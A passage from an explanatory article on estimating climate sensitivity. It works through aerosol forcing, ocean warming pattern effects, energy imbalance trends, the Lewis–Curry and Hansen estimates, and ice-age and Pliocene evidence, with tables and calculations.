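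The measurement errors are larger than these differences. Increasing the imbalance across its 90% range, from 0.78 to 1.46 W/m², raises S from 2.3 to 3.3 °C when the other inputs stay fixed. The uncertainty in measured warming, ±0.13 °C, changes S by about a quarter of a degree. Increasing the forcing across its range, from 2.35 to 3.83 W/m², lowers S from 4.4 to 2.0 °C. Most of the forcing uncertainty comes from aerosols.

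### How much pollution has hidden

Aerosols are tiny particles and droplets in the air. The most important ones for climate form from sulphur dioxide, which power stations, factories and ships emit when they burn fuel containing sulphur. These aerosols reflect sunlight and act as seeds for cloud droplets. A polluted cloud has more droplets, and smaller ones, which makes it brighter. Both effects cool the planet, so they offset part of the greenhouse forcing.

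Forster and colleagues estimate the forcing from the long-lived greenhouse gases at 3.58 W/m², with an uncertainty of about a tenth either way. Their estimate for aerosols is −0.96 W/m², with a range of −1.58 to −0.40, so the strongest plausible aerosol forcing is about four times the weakest. About four fifths of the central value comes from the effect of aerosols on clouds. The next table repeats the first calculation above, changing only the aerosol forcing.

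| Aerosol forcing (W/m²) | Total human forcing (W/m²) | Sensitivity S |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | 3.66 | 2.1 °C |
| −0.70 | 3.36 | 2.4 °C |
| −0.96 | 3.10 | 2.7 °C |
| −1.30 | 2.76 | 3.3 °C |
| −1.58 | 2.48 | 4.0 °C |
| −1.90 | 2.16 | 5.2 °C |

The last row uses the lower limit that the same team gave for 1750–2024, before the newest revision. Every row fits the observed 1.37 °C equally well, because the more greenhouse warming aerosols have hidden, the more sensitive the planet must be to have warmed this much. Climate models show the same trade-off. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* that a model with strong aerosol cooling and high sensitivity can produce much the same past warming as one with weak cooling and low sensitivity.

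The annual updates will not settle this, because they track how aerosol forcing changes with emissions from year to year but take its overall size from the IPCC's 2021 assessment. For the cloud effect, Forster assumes that the number of cloud droplets changes in proportion to emissions of sulphur, soot and organic particles, and that the forcing grows with the logarithm of the droplet number, so the first pollution in clean air has the largest effect. The sensitivity of droplets to each pollutant comes from thirteen climate models. The calculation draws 100,000 combinations of these sensitivities and scales each to match a value drawn from the IPCC's 2021 range for the cloud effect, which was −1.7 to −0.3 W/m² for the decade to 2014.

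### The pattern of ocean warming

The formula also assumes that λ will stay the same as it has been during the warming so far. This is doubtful because λ depends on where the ocean warms, which is known as the pattern effect.

Since about 1980, the western tropical Pacific has warmed much more than the eastern, and much of the Southern Ocean has warmed slowly or, for long stretches, cooled. Deep, cold water rises to the surface in both of these lagging regions, which delays their warming. Tropical storms reach highest over the western Pacific, and the heat they release there spreads through the upper air of the whole tropics, where it escapes easily to space. The warm upper air also strengthens the lid of warm air over the cool eastern ocean, which preserves the low cloud there. Warming in the west therefore makes the planet shed a lot of heat per degree of warming, so λ is strongly negative.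 If the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean eventually catch up, the low cloud over them will thin, the planet will shed less heat per degree, and λ will move towards zero.

Sherwood and colleagues and the IPCC's 2021 assessment both estimate the difference between past and eventual λ at about 0.5 W/m² per °C, with an IPCC range of 0 to 1. With the 2025 inputs, the record gives λ = −1.98/1.37, or −1.45 W/m² per °C. Adding 0.5 changes λ to −0.95 and raises S from 2.7 to 4.2 °C.

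The correction raises S much more when aerosol cooling is strong. With the weakest cooling in the table (−0.40), S rises from 2.1 to 2.9 °C. With the strongest cooling that Forster and colleagues still consider likely (−1.58), it rises from 4.0 to 8.0 °C. If the correction is 1.0, the top of the IPCC's range, that strongest cooling puts λ slightly above zero and the formula gives no finite value for S. The warming record is therefore a poor guide to the upper limit. S is low only if aerosol cooling is weak and the pattern effect is small, but it is high whenever λ ends up close to zero after two uncertain subtractions, and the record itself doesn't rule that out.

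However, a correction of 0.5 is probably too large for data that run to 2025. Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude of the energy imbalance*, compare maps of temperature trends and find delayed warming or cooling in the eastern Pacific from 1980 to 2005, but more warming there from 2006 to 2025. If the pattern effect has been fading, data that include the later years need a smaller correction. A correction of 0.2 would give 3.2 °C.

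Scientists disagree about why the pattern arose. It could be natural variability, in which case it will reverse. It could be a slow stage in the response to greenhouse gases, which would also end, but perhaps not for many decades. It could also be a lasting response that climate models simulate incorrectly, since most show stronger warming in the eastern Pacific than has occurred. In that last case, the low λ of recent decades would be a better guide to this century than the models, and warming would be slower than the corrected figures imply. The size of the correction also depends on which record of sea temperature researchers use.

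### The low estimates of Lewis and Curry

Nicholas Lewis and Judith Curry obtained the best-known low estimates from this method. In *The Impact of Recent Forcing and Ocean Heat Uptake Data on Estimates of Climate Sensitivity* (2018), they compared 1869–1882 with 2007–2016, two periods with similar volcanic activity and natural variability. Their median sensitivity was 1.50 °C, with a 90% range of 1.05 to 2.45 °C. Using temperature data with the gaps filled in, mainly in the fast-warming Arctic and other places with few thermometers, raised the median to 1.66 °C and the range to 1.15 to 2.7 °C. Their median TCR, the warming at the time CO2 doubles, was 1.20 °C with the original data and 1.33 °C with the filled-in data. They concluded that most climate models of the time were too sensitive to fit the observed warming.

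The matched periods were chosen carefully, and critics have found little wrong with the arithmetic. They object to the inputs and to the assumption that λ is constant.

Lewis and Curry's lower estimate relied on the fourth version of the temperature record kept by the British Met Office and the University of East Anglia. Boardman and colleagues note that the fifth version shows more warming, particularly after 2000, because of better sea and land measurements and better methods for filling gaps. Lewis and Curry also trimmed the strong-cooling end of the IPCC's aerosol range, citing recent evidence against it, and this lowers the upper limit on sensitivity.

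Allowing for feedbacks that change with time raised Lewis and Curry's median to 1.76 °C, but they judged that the pattern of sea warming had introduced only a minor bias. *Sea-surface Temperature Pattern Effects Have Slowed Global Warming* (Armour and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion about this "pattern effect", using simulations in which the atmosphere responds to prescribed sea temperatures. Even so, adding 0.5 to the λ implied by the 1.66 °C estimate raises that estimate only to 2.1 °C, so the pattern effect alone does not explain the whole difference between Lewis and Curry's result and the IPCC's 3 °C.

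New data account for most of the remaining gap. With warming and the energy imbalance at their 2025 values, a sensitivity of 1.5 °C would require a total forcing of 4.7 W/m². Greenhouse gases and the other non-aerosol forcings supply only about 4.1 W/m², so aerosols would need to have a warming effect of 0.6 W/m², which contradicts almost everything known about them. A sensitivity of 2.0 °C would require an aerosol forcing of about −0.25 W/m², just outside the likely range, but it becomes more plausible if the imbalance or the warming is at the low end of its range. The past decade of measurements is inconsistent with the very low estimates but consistent with values a little above 2 °C. Boardman and colleagues cite an estimate of about 2.2 °C, with a range of 1.6 to 3.0 °C, that already allows for pattern effects.

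### The growing imbalance

Much of the change since 2018 comes from the energy imbalance. Forster and colleagues find that it rose from an average of 0.40 W/m² over 1976–1995 to 1.04 W/m² over 2006–2025. Between 2001 and 2025 it grew by about 0.30 W/m² per decade according to measurements of ocean warming, and by 0.44 according to satellites, each with an uncertainty of about 0.1.

The two methods depend on each other to some extent. The CERES satellite programme measures incoming sunlight, reflected sunlight and emitted heat. It tracks changes well, but its raw total is off by several W/m², far more than the imbalance. The CERES team therefore adjusts the data to match the heat uptake measured by ocean floats between 2005 and 2015. The ocean data set the level of the imbalance, and the satellites supply the year-to-year changes and the split between sunlight and heat.

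The energy imbalance has grown faster than most climate models simulate, which has led to a dispute over whether the models' sensitivity is too low. In *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance*, Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025) compared the satellite record for 2001–2023 with the global models that research centres had prepared for the IPCC's 2021 assessment. The models' sensitivities ranged from 1.9 to 5.6 °C.

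The total growth in the imbalance had no clear relation to a model's sensitivity. A sensitive model loses more cloud, snow and ice and so absorbs more sunlight, but it also warms more and emits more heat, and these two changes largely offset each other. The separate trends in absorbed sunlight and emitted heat are more informative. Satellites show both rising, with a steep rise in absorbed sunlight. Every model with a sensitivity below 2.5 °C had weak trends in both. By a strict statistical test, all models at 2.93 °C or below fell outside the satellite range.

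Myhre and colleagues considered how a low-sensitivity model might still be right. One possibility is that aerosol pollution fell faster than the models assumed, which would let in more sunlight without any feedback. The models already include a positive aerosol forcing trend of about 0.16 W/m² per decade. For models with a sensitivity of 2.5 °C to match the sunlight trend, the real aerosol trend would have to be at least 50% larger. Another possibility is the pattern of sea warming. In simulations that used observed sea temperatures, one low-sensitivity model moved a little closer to the satellite measurements but remained well below them.

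These checks are useful, but the result has limits. A few runs of less sensitive models came close to matching one of the two trends. For example, one of 50 runs from a model with a sensitivity of 2.6 °C had a sunlight trend above 0.4 W/m² per decade. The satellites also measured more extra sunlight per degree of warming than any of the models produced. A shared error or missing forcing may explain why every model fell short, which makes it less convincing to rank the models by how far they missed. Models with sensitivities of 4 °C or more had trends ranging widely from weak to strong, so the comparison does little to constrain how high sensitivity could be.

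Bimpiri and colleagues interpreted the same satellite record differently. They used 239 runs of 30 models, whereas Myhre's team had used only one run per model in the comparison that showed the 2023 imbalance above every simulation. Each run contains one random sequence of El Niño years and other natural swings, so many runs are needed to show the range a model can produce. Many models also lose or create energy, so even without any forcing their imbalances range from about −3 to more than +4 W/m². Bimpiri's team subtracted this error from each model's results.

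With these changes, every observed year lay within the range of the simulations, including the record of 1.8 W/m² in 2023. Thirteen of the 30 models matched the average imbalance for 2001–2025, but only 10 matched the trend, and 22 disagreed with the trend over 1985–2025. One suspected cause was that the instructions for the simulations add a constant amount of volcanic dust from 2015, which would lower the imbalance partway through the record. Only a handful of models showed this drop, so it does not explain the general shortfall in the simulated trends.

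The average level of the imbalance, unlike its trend, closely followed sensitivity across the models. At a given forcing, a more sensitive planet has offset less of the forcing by warming, so it is still taking in more heat. Models with sensitivities of 3 to 5 °C best matched the observed level. This range is reliable only if the models have roughly the right forcing, because a model with too much aerosol cooling would have too small an imbalance whatever its sensitivity.

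Both studies count against sensitivities well below 3 °C, but their interpretations of the fast trend differ. Bimpiri and colleagues note that the models' imbalance is too high at the start of the satellite record and too low at the end. They think this fits natural variability, or forcings wrongly applied in the simulations, better than it fits sensitivity being too low across the models. The early 2000s had many La Niña years, when the eastern Pacific is cool and cloudy, and later years had more warming there. Bimpiri and colleagues also say they cannot clearly separate these explanations with present data.

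The evidence on aerosols also conflicts. Bimpiri and colleagues cite one study that found falling aerosol emissions had helped to raise the imbalance, and another, based on observations and weather reconstructions, that found aerosols had made little difference. Ceppi and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline in low cloud, which let in much of the extra sunlight, to a combination of cloud feedback from warming, the fall in aerosols, and the direct effect of greenhouse gases on clouds. Only the cloud feedback counts towards λ. The other two belong in the forcing F, so treating the whole loss of cloud as feedback would overestimate sensitivity.

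### What the rate of warming implies

TCR avoids some of these difficulties, because the planet is already warming under steadily rising forcing and nobody has to work out how much more warming the ocean will eventually allow. Leaving the imbalance out of the formula gives a rough value:

TCR = 3.93 × 1.37 / 3.10 = 1.7 °C

Researchers usually get a more careful estimate from a regression across climate models, as in the previous section. They use the warming of recent decades as the measurable quantity because models that have warmed faster tend to have a higher TCR. Most of these studies use the decades after about 1975 because aerosol forcing changed much less than greenhouse forcing then.

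Boardman and colleagues used 31 models and the observed warming between 1975–1985 and 2014–2024, averaged across four temperature records. They estimated a transient climate response (TCR) of 1.81 °C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33 °C. The central value is almost identical to the IPCC's 1.8 °C. With data only to 2019, the estimate was 1.76 °C, so adding the years through 2024 raised it by 0.05 °C. They conclude that the record heat of 2023 and 2024 does not justify raising the likely range.

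Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming*, estimate a TCR of 1.9 to 2.6 °C. They ran two regressions. One used warming since 1981 and gave 1.2 to 2.2 °C, much like earlier work. The other used satellite trends in absorbed sunlight and emitted heat for 2001–2024, which Myhre and colleagues had also studied, and gave 1.8 to 3.0 °C. The best estimate from each regression lay outside the other's range, and no model matched both the observed warming and the observed energy trends.

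They tried to reconcile the two estimates by removing natural variability. A statistical model trained on simulations used each year's temperature map to estimate how much natural swings had raised or lowered the global average. Removing those swings raised the warming-based estimate from 1.7 to 1.8 °C. Using only the warming since 2001 raised it to 2.0 °C, which made the two estimates compatible. They took the final range from the overlap, with the lower limit set by the energy trends and the upper limit by the warming since 2001.

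The range is doubtful because it relies on the overlap between two lines of evidence. The overlap narrows as they disagree more, so greater conflict makes the result look more certain. A careful combination would normally widen the range instead. The upper limit also rests on 24 years that end with a strong El Niño. Gyuleva and colleagues say that a more cautious choice, based on the longer record, would be 2.3 °C. They also cannot rule out that variability explains the higher estimate from the shorter period.

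Their work does show why estimates based on warming up to 2014 were too low. Natural variability was cooling the planet in those years, and this and the missing decade of data together lowered the TCR estimates by about 0.3 °C. Most of the cooling influence on the trend had gone by 2024, so the estimate by Boardman and colleagues, who use data up to that year, is already mostly free of it. The two ranges overlap from 1.9 to 2.3 °C. The best estimate of TCR from the warming record alone is still close to 1.8 °C, but the energy trends suggest that the true value is more likely to be above this than below it.

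### Acceleration and Hansen's case for 4.5 °C

Warming has sped up. The IPCC assessed the trend over 1980–2020 at 0.19 °C per decade. Forster and colleagues find that human causes warmed the planet by 0.27 °C per decade over 2016–2025, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4, and that the raw measurements show 0.30 °C per decade. They attribute the acceleration since the 2000s mainly to falling aerosol pollution, on top of continued warming from CO2. Faster warming does not by itself mean higher sensitivity, because a planet with a fixed λ also warms faster if the forcing grows faster.

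James Hansen, Pushker Kharecha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Global Warming Has Accelerated* that sensitivity is nevertheless about 4.5 °C. Global temperature jumped by more than 0.4 °C over 2023 and 2024. They attribute about half of the jump to El Niño, and most of the rest to an international rule that cut the sulphur in ships' fuel in 2020. They estimate that the rule added about 0.5 W/m² of forcing, based on satellite maps in which reflected sunlight fell most over the busy shipping regions of the North Pacific and North Atlantic. They reason that if cutting one source of aerosols had such a large effect, total aerosol cooling must be stronger than the IPCC estimates, which implies a higher sensitivity (see the table above).

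Their second argument is based on the planet's darkening. The share of incoming sunlight that Earth reflects has fallen by about half a percentage point, which adds 1.7 W/m² of absorbed energy. They attribute only part of that to reduced ship pollution and lost ice, and most of the rest to cloud feedback.

The ship estimate has drawn the most criticism. In *Has Reducing Ship Emissions Brought Forward Global Warming?*, Gettelman and colleagues (2024) put the forcing from the rule at 0.12 W/m². Forster and colleagues estimate that sulphur emissions from shipping fell from 10.4 to 2.0 million tonnes in 2020, about a tenth of the world total. They estimate that *all* the decline in sulphur emissions since 2019 has added around 0.1 W/m². The maps do not isolate the effect of ships either, because China's cleaner air also affects the North Pacific, and warming seas thin the clouds in the same places.

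Subtracting 0.5 W/m² for ships and a smaller amount for ice leaves about 1 W/m² of darkening. The planet warmed by roughly 0.6 °C during the satellite record, so if all of this remainder were cloud feedback, the feedback would be more than 1.5 W/m² per °C, over three times the central process-based estimate for all clouds. Even allowing for the extra heat that escapes when clouds thin, a feedback that size would imply a climate sensitivity far above 4.5 °C. Some of the darkening must therefore come from variability, or from direct effects of aerosols and greenhouse gases on clouds.

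Temperatures since the spike have also been less exceptional. The average temperature in 2024 was 1.51 °C above that of the late nineteenth century, and about 0.15 °C above the level that Forster and colleagues attribute to human activity. In 2025 it fell to 1.39 °C above the late nineteenth century, within a few hundredths of a degree of the human-caused level. They describe 2025 as a normal year for the present climate, after allowing for a weak La Niña.

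This evidence does not rule out a sensitivity of 4.5 °C. With the 2025 energy budget and no pattern correction, a sensitivity that high would imply an aerosol forcing of about −1.7 W/m², which is beyond the likely range. With a pattern correction of 0.5, the implied forcing is only −1.06 W/m², close to the central estimate. Hansen and colleagues could therefore be right about sensitivity even if they are wrong about the effect of ship emissions. They have less support for excluding 3 °C, because the central aerosol forcing and a pattern correction of about 0.15 give almost exactly that sensitivity.

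## Evidence from past climates

Modern measurements cannot exclude a high sensitivity because the cooling from pollution is unknown and the pattern of ocean warming is unsettled. Ancient climates largely avoid both problems. The planet has spent long periods much colder or much warmer than now, with less or more CO2 in the air, and each time it had thousands of years to come into balance. Two periods matter most for estimates of sensitivity. At the Last Glacial Maximum, about 21,000 years ago, ice sheets covered much of Canada and northern Eurasia. In the middle of the Pliocene, a little over 3 million years ago, CO2 was close to 400 parts per million (ppm), not far below its present level.

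### Reconstructing temperature and CO2

Researchers infer ancient sea temperatures from proxies, chemical traces that varied with temperature when they formed. Three proxies supply most of the evidence for the Pliocene. Some algae make fatty molecules called alkenones, which have fewer double bonds in warmer water. Microbes called archaea build membrane molecules with more rings in warmer water. Foraminifera, plankton with chalky shells, take up more magnesium in warmer water. The remains sink and build up in layers of mud that geologists can date. *Pliocene Warmth and Patterns of Climate Change Inferred From Paleoclimate Data Assimilation* (Tierney, King and colleagues, 2025) compiles 116 such records from 88 sites. The typical error is about 1.5 °C for alkenones, 2.2 °C for magnesium and 3.5 °C for the archaeal molecules.

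Earlier estimates of ice-age temperatures relied on which species lived where, and assumed that each species had always preferred the same temperatures as today. If some species adapted to the cold, that method understates the cooling. Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2023) recall in *Global warming in the pipeline* that they came to suspect this in the 1980s, when they put the species-based sea temperatures into a climate model with ice-age greenhouse gases. The modeled planet lost close to 3 W/m² more energy than it absorbed. A climate that lasted for millennia cannot have been so far out of balance, so the real sea was probably colder. Later evidence from noble gases, which dissolve more readily in cold water, also points to greater cooling. Their concentrations in ancient groundwater indicate that land between 45°S and 35°N was 5.8 ± 0.6 °C colder at the glacial maximum.

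Proxies cover only scattered points, so researchers fill the gaps with data assimilation, which starts from a set of climate simulations and shifts them towards the proxy data. Suppose the simulations show 3 °C of warming at one site, with a spread of 1.5 °C, while the shells there indicate 5 °C, with an error of 1.5 °C. The two are equally uncertain, so the estimate for the site moves halfway, to 4 °C. The method also adjusts estimates for places without data. If simulations that are 1 °C warmer at this site tend to be 0.6 °C warmer over the whole globe, the global estimate rises by 0.6 °C.

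The simulations matter a great deal where data are sparse. Tierney and colleagues tested this by changing the set of simulations. Their estimate of global warming in the Pliocene hardly changed, but their estimates of the change in the temperature difference between the western and eastern Pacific ranged from −0.4 to −1.1 °C.

The best evidence of past CO2 levels is air trapped in Antarctic ice, which gives a continuous record of the last 800,000 years. Older ice survives in pieces in the Allan Hills of Antarctica, and two papers summarised by Nature Asia in 2026 used it to extend measurements of CO2, methane and ocean temperature to about 3 million years ago. But *Ice cores from the Allan Hills, Antarctica show relatively stable atmospheric CO2*, a preprint of the CO2 work, explains that mixing has blurred the record in the oldest ice, so it shows long-term averages but not the swings between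 cold and warm periods. For earlier times, researchers depend on much less exact proxies for CO2, such as the chemistry of fossil shells and the density of pores in fossil leaves.

### Why the ice sheets count as a forcing

For a climate in balance, N is zero and the energy equation reduces to λ = −ΔF/ΔT. Hansen and colleagues argue that the imbalance at the glacial maximum, averaged over a thousand years, was below 0.1 W/m², because a larger one would have changed sea level or temperature more than the records show. The ocean's heat uptake, which complicates the modern calculation, can therefore be neglected.

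Ice sheets grew as the planet cooled and amplified the cooling, so they would ordinarily be called a feedback. But ECS is defined with ice sheets held fixed, so to estimate it from the ice age, researchers have to count the ice sheets as a forcing, along with the greenhouse gases, which also fell partly in response to cooling. This choice greatly changes the result. Hansen and colleagues put the cooling at 7 °C and the change in greenhouse gas forcing at 2.25 W/m². Attributing all the cooling to the gases would give over 12 °C per doubling of CO2, but that figure would apply only to a world with vast ice sheets still able to grow or melt.

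The forcing estimates that Sherwood and colleagues compiled for the glacial maximum are as follows. CO2 was about 190 ppm, against 284 before industrialisation.

| Change at the Last Glacial Maximum | Forcing (W/m²) |
|---|---|
| Ice sheets and lower sea level | −3.2 |
| CO2 | −2.3 |
| Vegetation | −1.1 |
| Dust and other natural aerosols | −1.0 |
| Methane | −0.6 |
| Nitrous oxide | −0.3 |
| Total, after rounding | −8.4 |

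If the planet was 6 °C colder, λ was −8.4/6, or −1.4 W/m² per °C, and a forcing of 4.0 W/m² would cause 2.9 °C of warming. The total forcing excluding CO2 is uncertain by 2 W/m² and the cooling by 1 °C, which together make λ uncertain by about 0.4 W/m² per °C.

The same numbers show why evidence from a cold climate limits how high sensitivity could be. If sensitivity were 5 °C, λ would be −0.8 W m⁻² °C⁻¹, and a forcing of −8.4 W m⁻² would have cooled the planet by 10.5 °C. Recent reconstructions give a cooling of about 6 to 7 °C. The modern record provides no comparable limit because its aerosol forcing is so uncertain.

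### Hansen's case for 4.8 °C

Estimates of the glacial cooling have grown over the past 15 years. *Paleoclimate Implications for Human-Made Climate Change* (2011) used a cooling of 5 °C to estimate a sensitivity of 3 ± 0.5 °C. Tierney's group later found a cooling of 6.1 °C, and a reconstruction led by Matthew Osman found 7.0 ± 1 °C. Tierney attributes the difference between these two results mainly to the longer period that the 6.1 °C estimate averages over.

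Hansen and colleagues use 7 °C. Their forcing is 2.25 W/m² from greenhouse gases and 3.5 from changes in the surface (ice, vegetation and the sea bed that falling seas exposed). The calculation is

7 / (2.25 + 3.5) = 1.22 °C per W/m²

or about 4.8 °C for doubled CO2 after rounding, with a 95% range of 1.2 °C either way. They check it against the previous ice age, which ended in a slightly warmer interval called the Eemian about 125,000 years ago. A warming of 7.5 °C and a forcing of 5.5 W/m² give 1.36 °C per W/m², or about 5.4 °C per doubling. The check is weaker, because the temperature of the earlier glacial period has no comparable reconstruction and Hansen and colleagues had to estimate it from deep-ocean temperatures.

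Hansen and colleagues argue that past climates give a more precise estimate of climate sensitivity than adding up feedbacks or using the modern record, because ice cores record greenhouse gases accurately and geologists know the extent of the ice. That is fair for the gases, but the surface forcing is less certain. They give it an uncertainty of 1 W/m² and call their overall error range inherently subjective.

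Hansen and colleagues' total forcing of 5.75 W/m² is also 2.7 below the total in the table. About 0.9 of the gap is in the greenhouse gases, partly because they measure the change from 7,000 years ago, when CO2 was lower than just before industrialisation. Another 0.8 is in the land surface. The last 1.0 is dust, which they leave out because they think natural aerosols respond to climate just as clouds do and so count as a feedback. Applying their result to modern warming assumes that dust responds now as it did to the ice age. But ice-age dust came from a drier planet with huge ice sheets, and the IPCC's central estimate for the combined feedback from vegetation, dust and gases other than CO2 is almost zero today. Counting dust as a forcing therefore seems safer for a modern estimate.

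In an editorial published with the paper, Rohling and von der Heydt (2023) compared 4.8 °C with the 3.2 °C given by two earlier assessments, one based on past climates and the other by Sherwood and colleagues. They noted that all three ranges overlap and that different choices about the data may explain part of the difference. They thought the higher value was enough to justify publishing the paper and continuing to work on the models.

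### What the ice did to the oceans

These calculations all assume that a watt per square metre from an ice sheet has the same effect as one from CO2. Cooper, Armour and colleagues tested that assumption in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (2024), and their result is the main reason to doubt 4.8 °C.

They began with maps of sea temperature and sea ice at the glacial maximum, taken from four reconstructions. In all four, the North Pacific and North Atlantic cooled far more than the average, especially near 40°N. The eventual pattern under doubled CO2, averaged from six long model runs, has no such feature. They then ran atmosphere models, which calculate winds, clouds and radiation above a sea surface set by the researchers. Each model simulated about 30 years with the sea temperatures of the past few thousand years, then repeated the run with those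 for doubled CO2 and with those of the glacial maximum. Greenhouse gases and ice sheets stayed at modern values throughout, so F did not change and λ was ΔN/ΔT. Five models used one of the glacial maps, and two of them used all four.

In every model λ was closer to zero for the glacial pattern than for the CO2 pattern. Cooper and colleagues write the difference as

Δλ = λ(doubled CO2) − λ(glacial)

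and estimate it at −0.37 W/m² per °C, with a standard deviation of 0.23. The cause is mostly cloud. Ice sheets a few kilometres high change the course of the winds as well as reflecting sunlight, and in simulations this chills the northern oceans downwind. Low cloud spreads over the colder water and reflects more sunlight, which cools the planet further. In the tropics, where temperature changes have the strongest stabilising effect, the sea cooled relatively little. Doubling CO2 today would not rebuild an ice sheet over Canada, so this additional amplification does not belong in a modern estimate.

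To remove it, they add Δλ to the glacial value:

ECS = −F₂ₓ / (λ(glacial) + Δλ)

With the forcing in the table and 6 °C of cooling, λ changes from −1.40 to −1.77, and ECS falls from 2.9 to 2.3 °C. The next table shows the same calculation for different amounts of cooling and both estimates of the forcing.

| Glacial cooling | Forcing −5.75, uncorrected | Forcing −5.75, corrected | Forcing −8.4, uncorrected | Forcing −8.4, corrected |
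|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 3.5 °C | 2.6 °C | 2.4 °C | 2.0 °C |
| 6 °C | 4.2 °C | 3.0 °C | 2.9 °C | 2.3 °C |
| 7 °C | 4.9 °C | 3.4 °C | 3.3 °C | 2.5 °C |

A value near 4.8 °C therefore requires the larger cooling, the smaller forcing and no pattern correction together. The disagreement over cooling is the least important of the three. Cooper and colleagues included Osman's reconstruction among the four they used, and Osman is an author of both papers.

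The published calculation differs from the table because it estimates S, which is about 6% below ECS, and replaces an older assumption that cold climates are less sensitive than warm ones. Sherwood and colleagues had used that assumption to raise their glacial estimate. With 6 °C of cooling, the most likely S from the glacial evidence falls by 1.3 °C, to 2.0 °C. By a rough calculation, about half of that fall comes from dropping the old assumption. The median is 2.4 °C, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 5.0 °C.

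To separate the effect of the pattern from that of the cold, Cooper and colleagues scaled both maps down to a global sea-surface cooling of 0.5 °C and reran three of the models. The pattern made the glacial climate more sensitive, and the lower temperature made it slightly less so. Cooper and Armour (2024) conclude in *Ice-age analysis suggests worst-case global warming is less likely* that climates colder than today's are not less sensitive overall once the effect of the ice sheets is included, although warmer climates probably are more sensitive.

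The correction moves λ away from zero, the opposite direction to the correction for the modern record, and so lowers the upper limit on sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 5 °C, the forcing in the table and this Δλ, the ice age would have been nearly 20 °C colder than the present.

### The Pliocene

The Pliocene is a closer match to the near future, since it was warmer than today and had similar CO2 levels. Greenland and West Antarctica had much less ice, sea level was about 20 m higher, and forest grew further north. Until recently the accepted estimate, based largely on models, was that the Pliocene was about 3 °C warmer than pre-industrial times. Tierney and colleagues found 4.1 °C of warming, with a 95% range of 3.0 to 5.3 °C, and derived a sensitivity of 4.8 °C, with a 90% range of 2.6 to 9.9 °C. They still found 3.9 °C of warming when they used only data from one well-dated warm interval,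 so their long averaging window did not cause the higher estimate.

*Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (Cooper, Armour and colleagues, 2026) uses Pliocene temperature maps in the same five atmosphere models. The reconstructions differ in detail, but all show the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic warming more than they do under CO2 alone. Smaller ice sheets changed ocean circulation and winds, and the closure of straits between the Pacific and the Arctic may have warmed the North Atlantic. Strong warming at these latitudes, relative to the tropics, weakens the lid of warm air over the sea and thins the low cloud. In all five models, λ was again closer to zero than under doubled CO2. The difference Δλ averages −0.37, which is by coincidence the same as for the ice age, but its standard deviation is larger, at 0.32.

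Their inputs allow the whole calculation to be followed. CO2 of 375 ppm gives

4.0 × ln(375/284) / ln 2 = 1.6 W/m²

Methane and nitrous oxide add 40% to the CO₂ forcing, bringing it to 2.2 W/m², and changes in ice, vegetation and coastlines add another 1.7 W/m². Dividing the total of 3.9 W/m² by 4.1 °C of warming gives a feedback parameter of λ = −0.96 with unrounded inputs. ECS is then 4.0/0.96, or 4.2 °C, without a pattern correction and 4.0/(0.96 + 0.37), or 3.0 °C, with one. Converting to S by the 6% factor gives 3.9 and 2.8 °C. The published most likely values of S, which allow for the uncertainty in every input, are slightly lower, at 3.7 °C without the correction and 2.7 °C with it.

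The Pliocene alone limits high values of climate sensitivity far less well than the ice age does. If every sensitivity from 0 to 20 °C is equally plausible at the start, Pliocene evidence gives a median of 3.8 °C and a 90% range of 1.9 to 12.9 °C. The Pliocene forcing is small, and its uncertainty of 1.2 W/m² is nearly a third of its size. The period contributes more when Cooper and colleagues combine it with the other evidence, and they obtain a 90% range of 2.1 to 4.0 °C from the combination.

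### Doubts about the correction

The Southern Ocean is the least certain part of the Pliocene result. Few proxy records come from there, and the amount it warmed accounts for much of the spread in Δλ. In long simulations with raised CO2, the Southern Ocean keeps warming for thousands of years, so some of the Pliocene pattern could be the eventual response to CO2 itself. If so, the correction removes warming that ought to count towards ECS. Cooper and colleagues reply that the ice-age maps show no matching extra cooling in the Southern Ocean, which would be odd if CO2 were the main cause. That argument is reasonable, but CO2 could still be a partial cause.

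The ice-age correction is based on better data in the northern oceans, where the data matter. It would change sign only if large parts of the Southern Ocean had warmed during the glacial maximum, as in some ensemble members of one reconstruction. Sea-temperature proxies and evidence for more Antarctic sea ice make this unlikely.

A further doubt is that the ice-age and Pliocene corrections come from the same five atmosphere models, three of which are successive versions of one American model. The reconstructions also share methods and some of their simulations. Cooper and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.56 between the two corrections and find that ignoring it changes the result by less than 0.1 °C. Their test covers only errors on which the models disagree, so it would miss an error that all five share, for example in how low cloud over cold seas responds to temperature. Models of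 this type do, however, broadly reproduce the observed relation between sea temperatures and the planet's energy balance. The pattern for doubled CO2 is also simulated, and the models have reproduced recent sea warming poorly. Replacing this pattern with a different one for each model changed Δλ to −0.44 for the Pliocene and moved the final range by no more than 0.1 °C.

The level of CO2 in the Pliocene matters just as much. Hansen and colleagues infer 300 to 350 ppm (about 300 ppm in the 2022 preprint of *Global warming in the pipeline*), below the 375 ppm that Cooper and colleagues use. Using 325 ppm in the calculation above raises the corrected ECS from 3.0 to 3.8 °C. But Hansen and colleagues calculate their figure from temperature by assuming a high sensitivity, so it is not independent evidence that sensitivity is high. The Allan Hills ice should help determine the CO2 level, although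 its oldest samples date from near the end of the warm period.

The correction applies only while the ice sheets stay roughly as they are today. Cooper and colleagues point out that losing the West Antarctic ice sheet could shift the pattern of ocean warming and bring back feedbacks like those of the Pliocene. In that case λ might move from about −1.33 towards −0.96, and the eventual warming from a doubling of CO₂ would rise from 3.0 towards 4.2 °C, not counting the added warming from sunlight that the lost ice no longer reflects. This would matter over centuries and longer, but it has little bearing on warming by 2100 unless the ice is lost much faster than expected.

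### Hotter worlds

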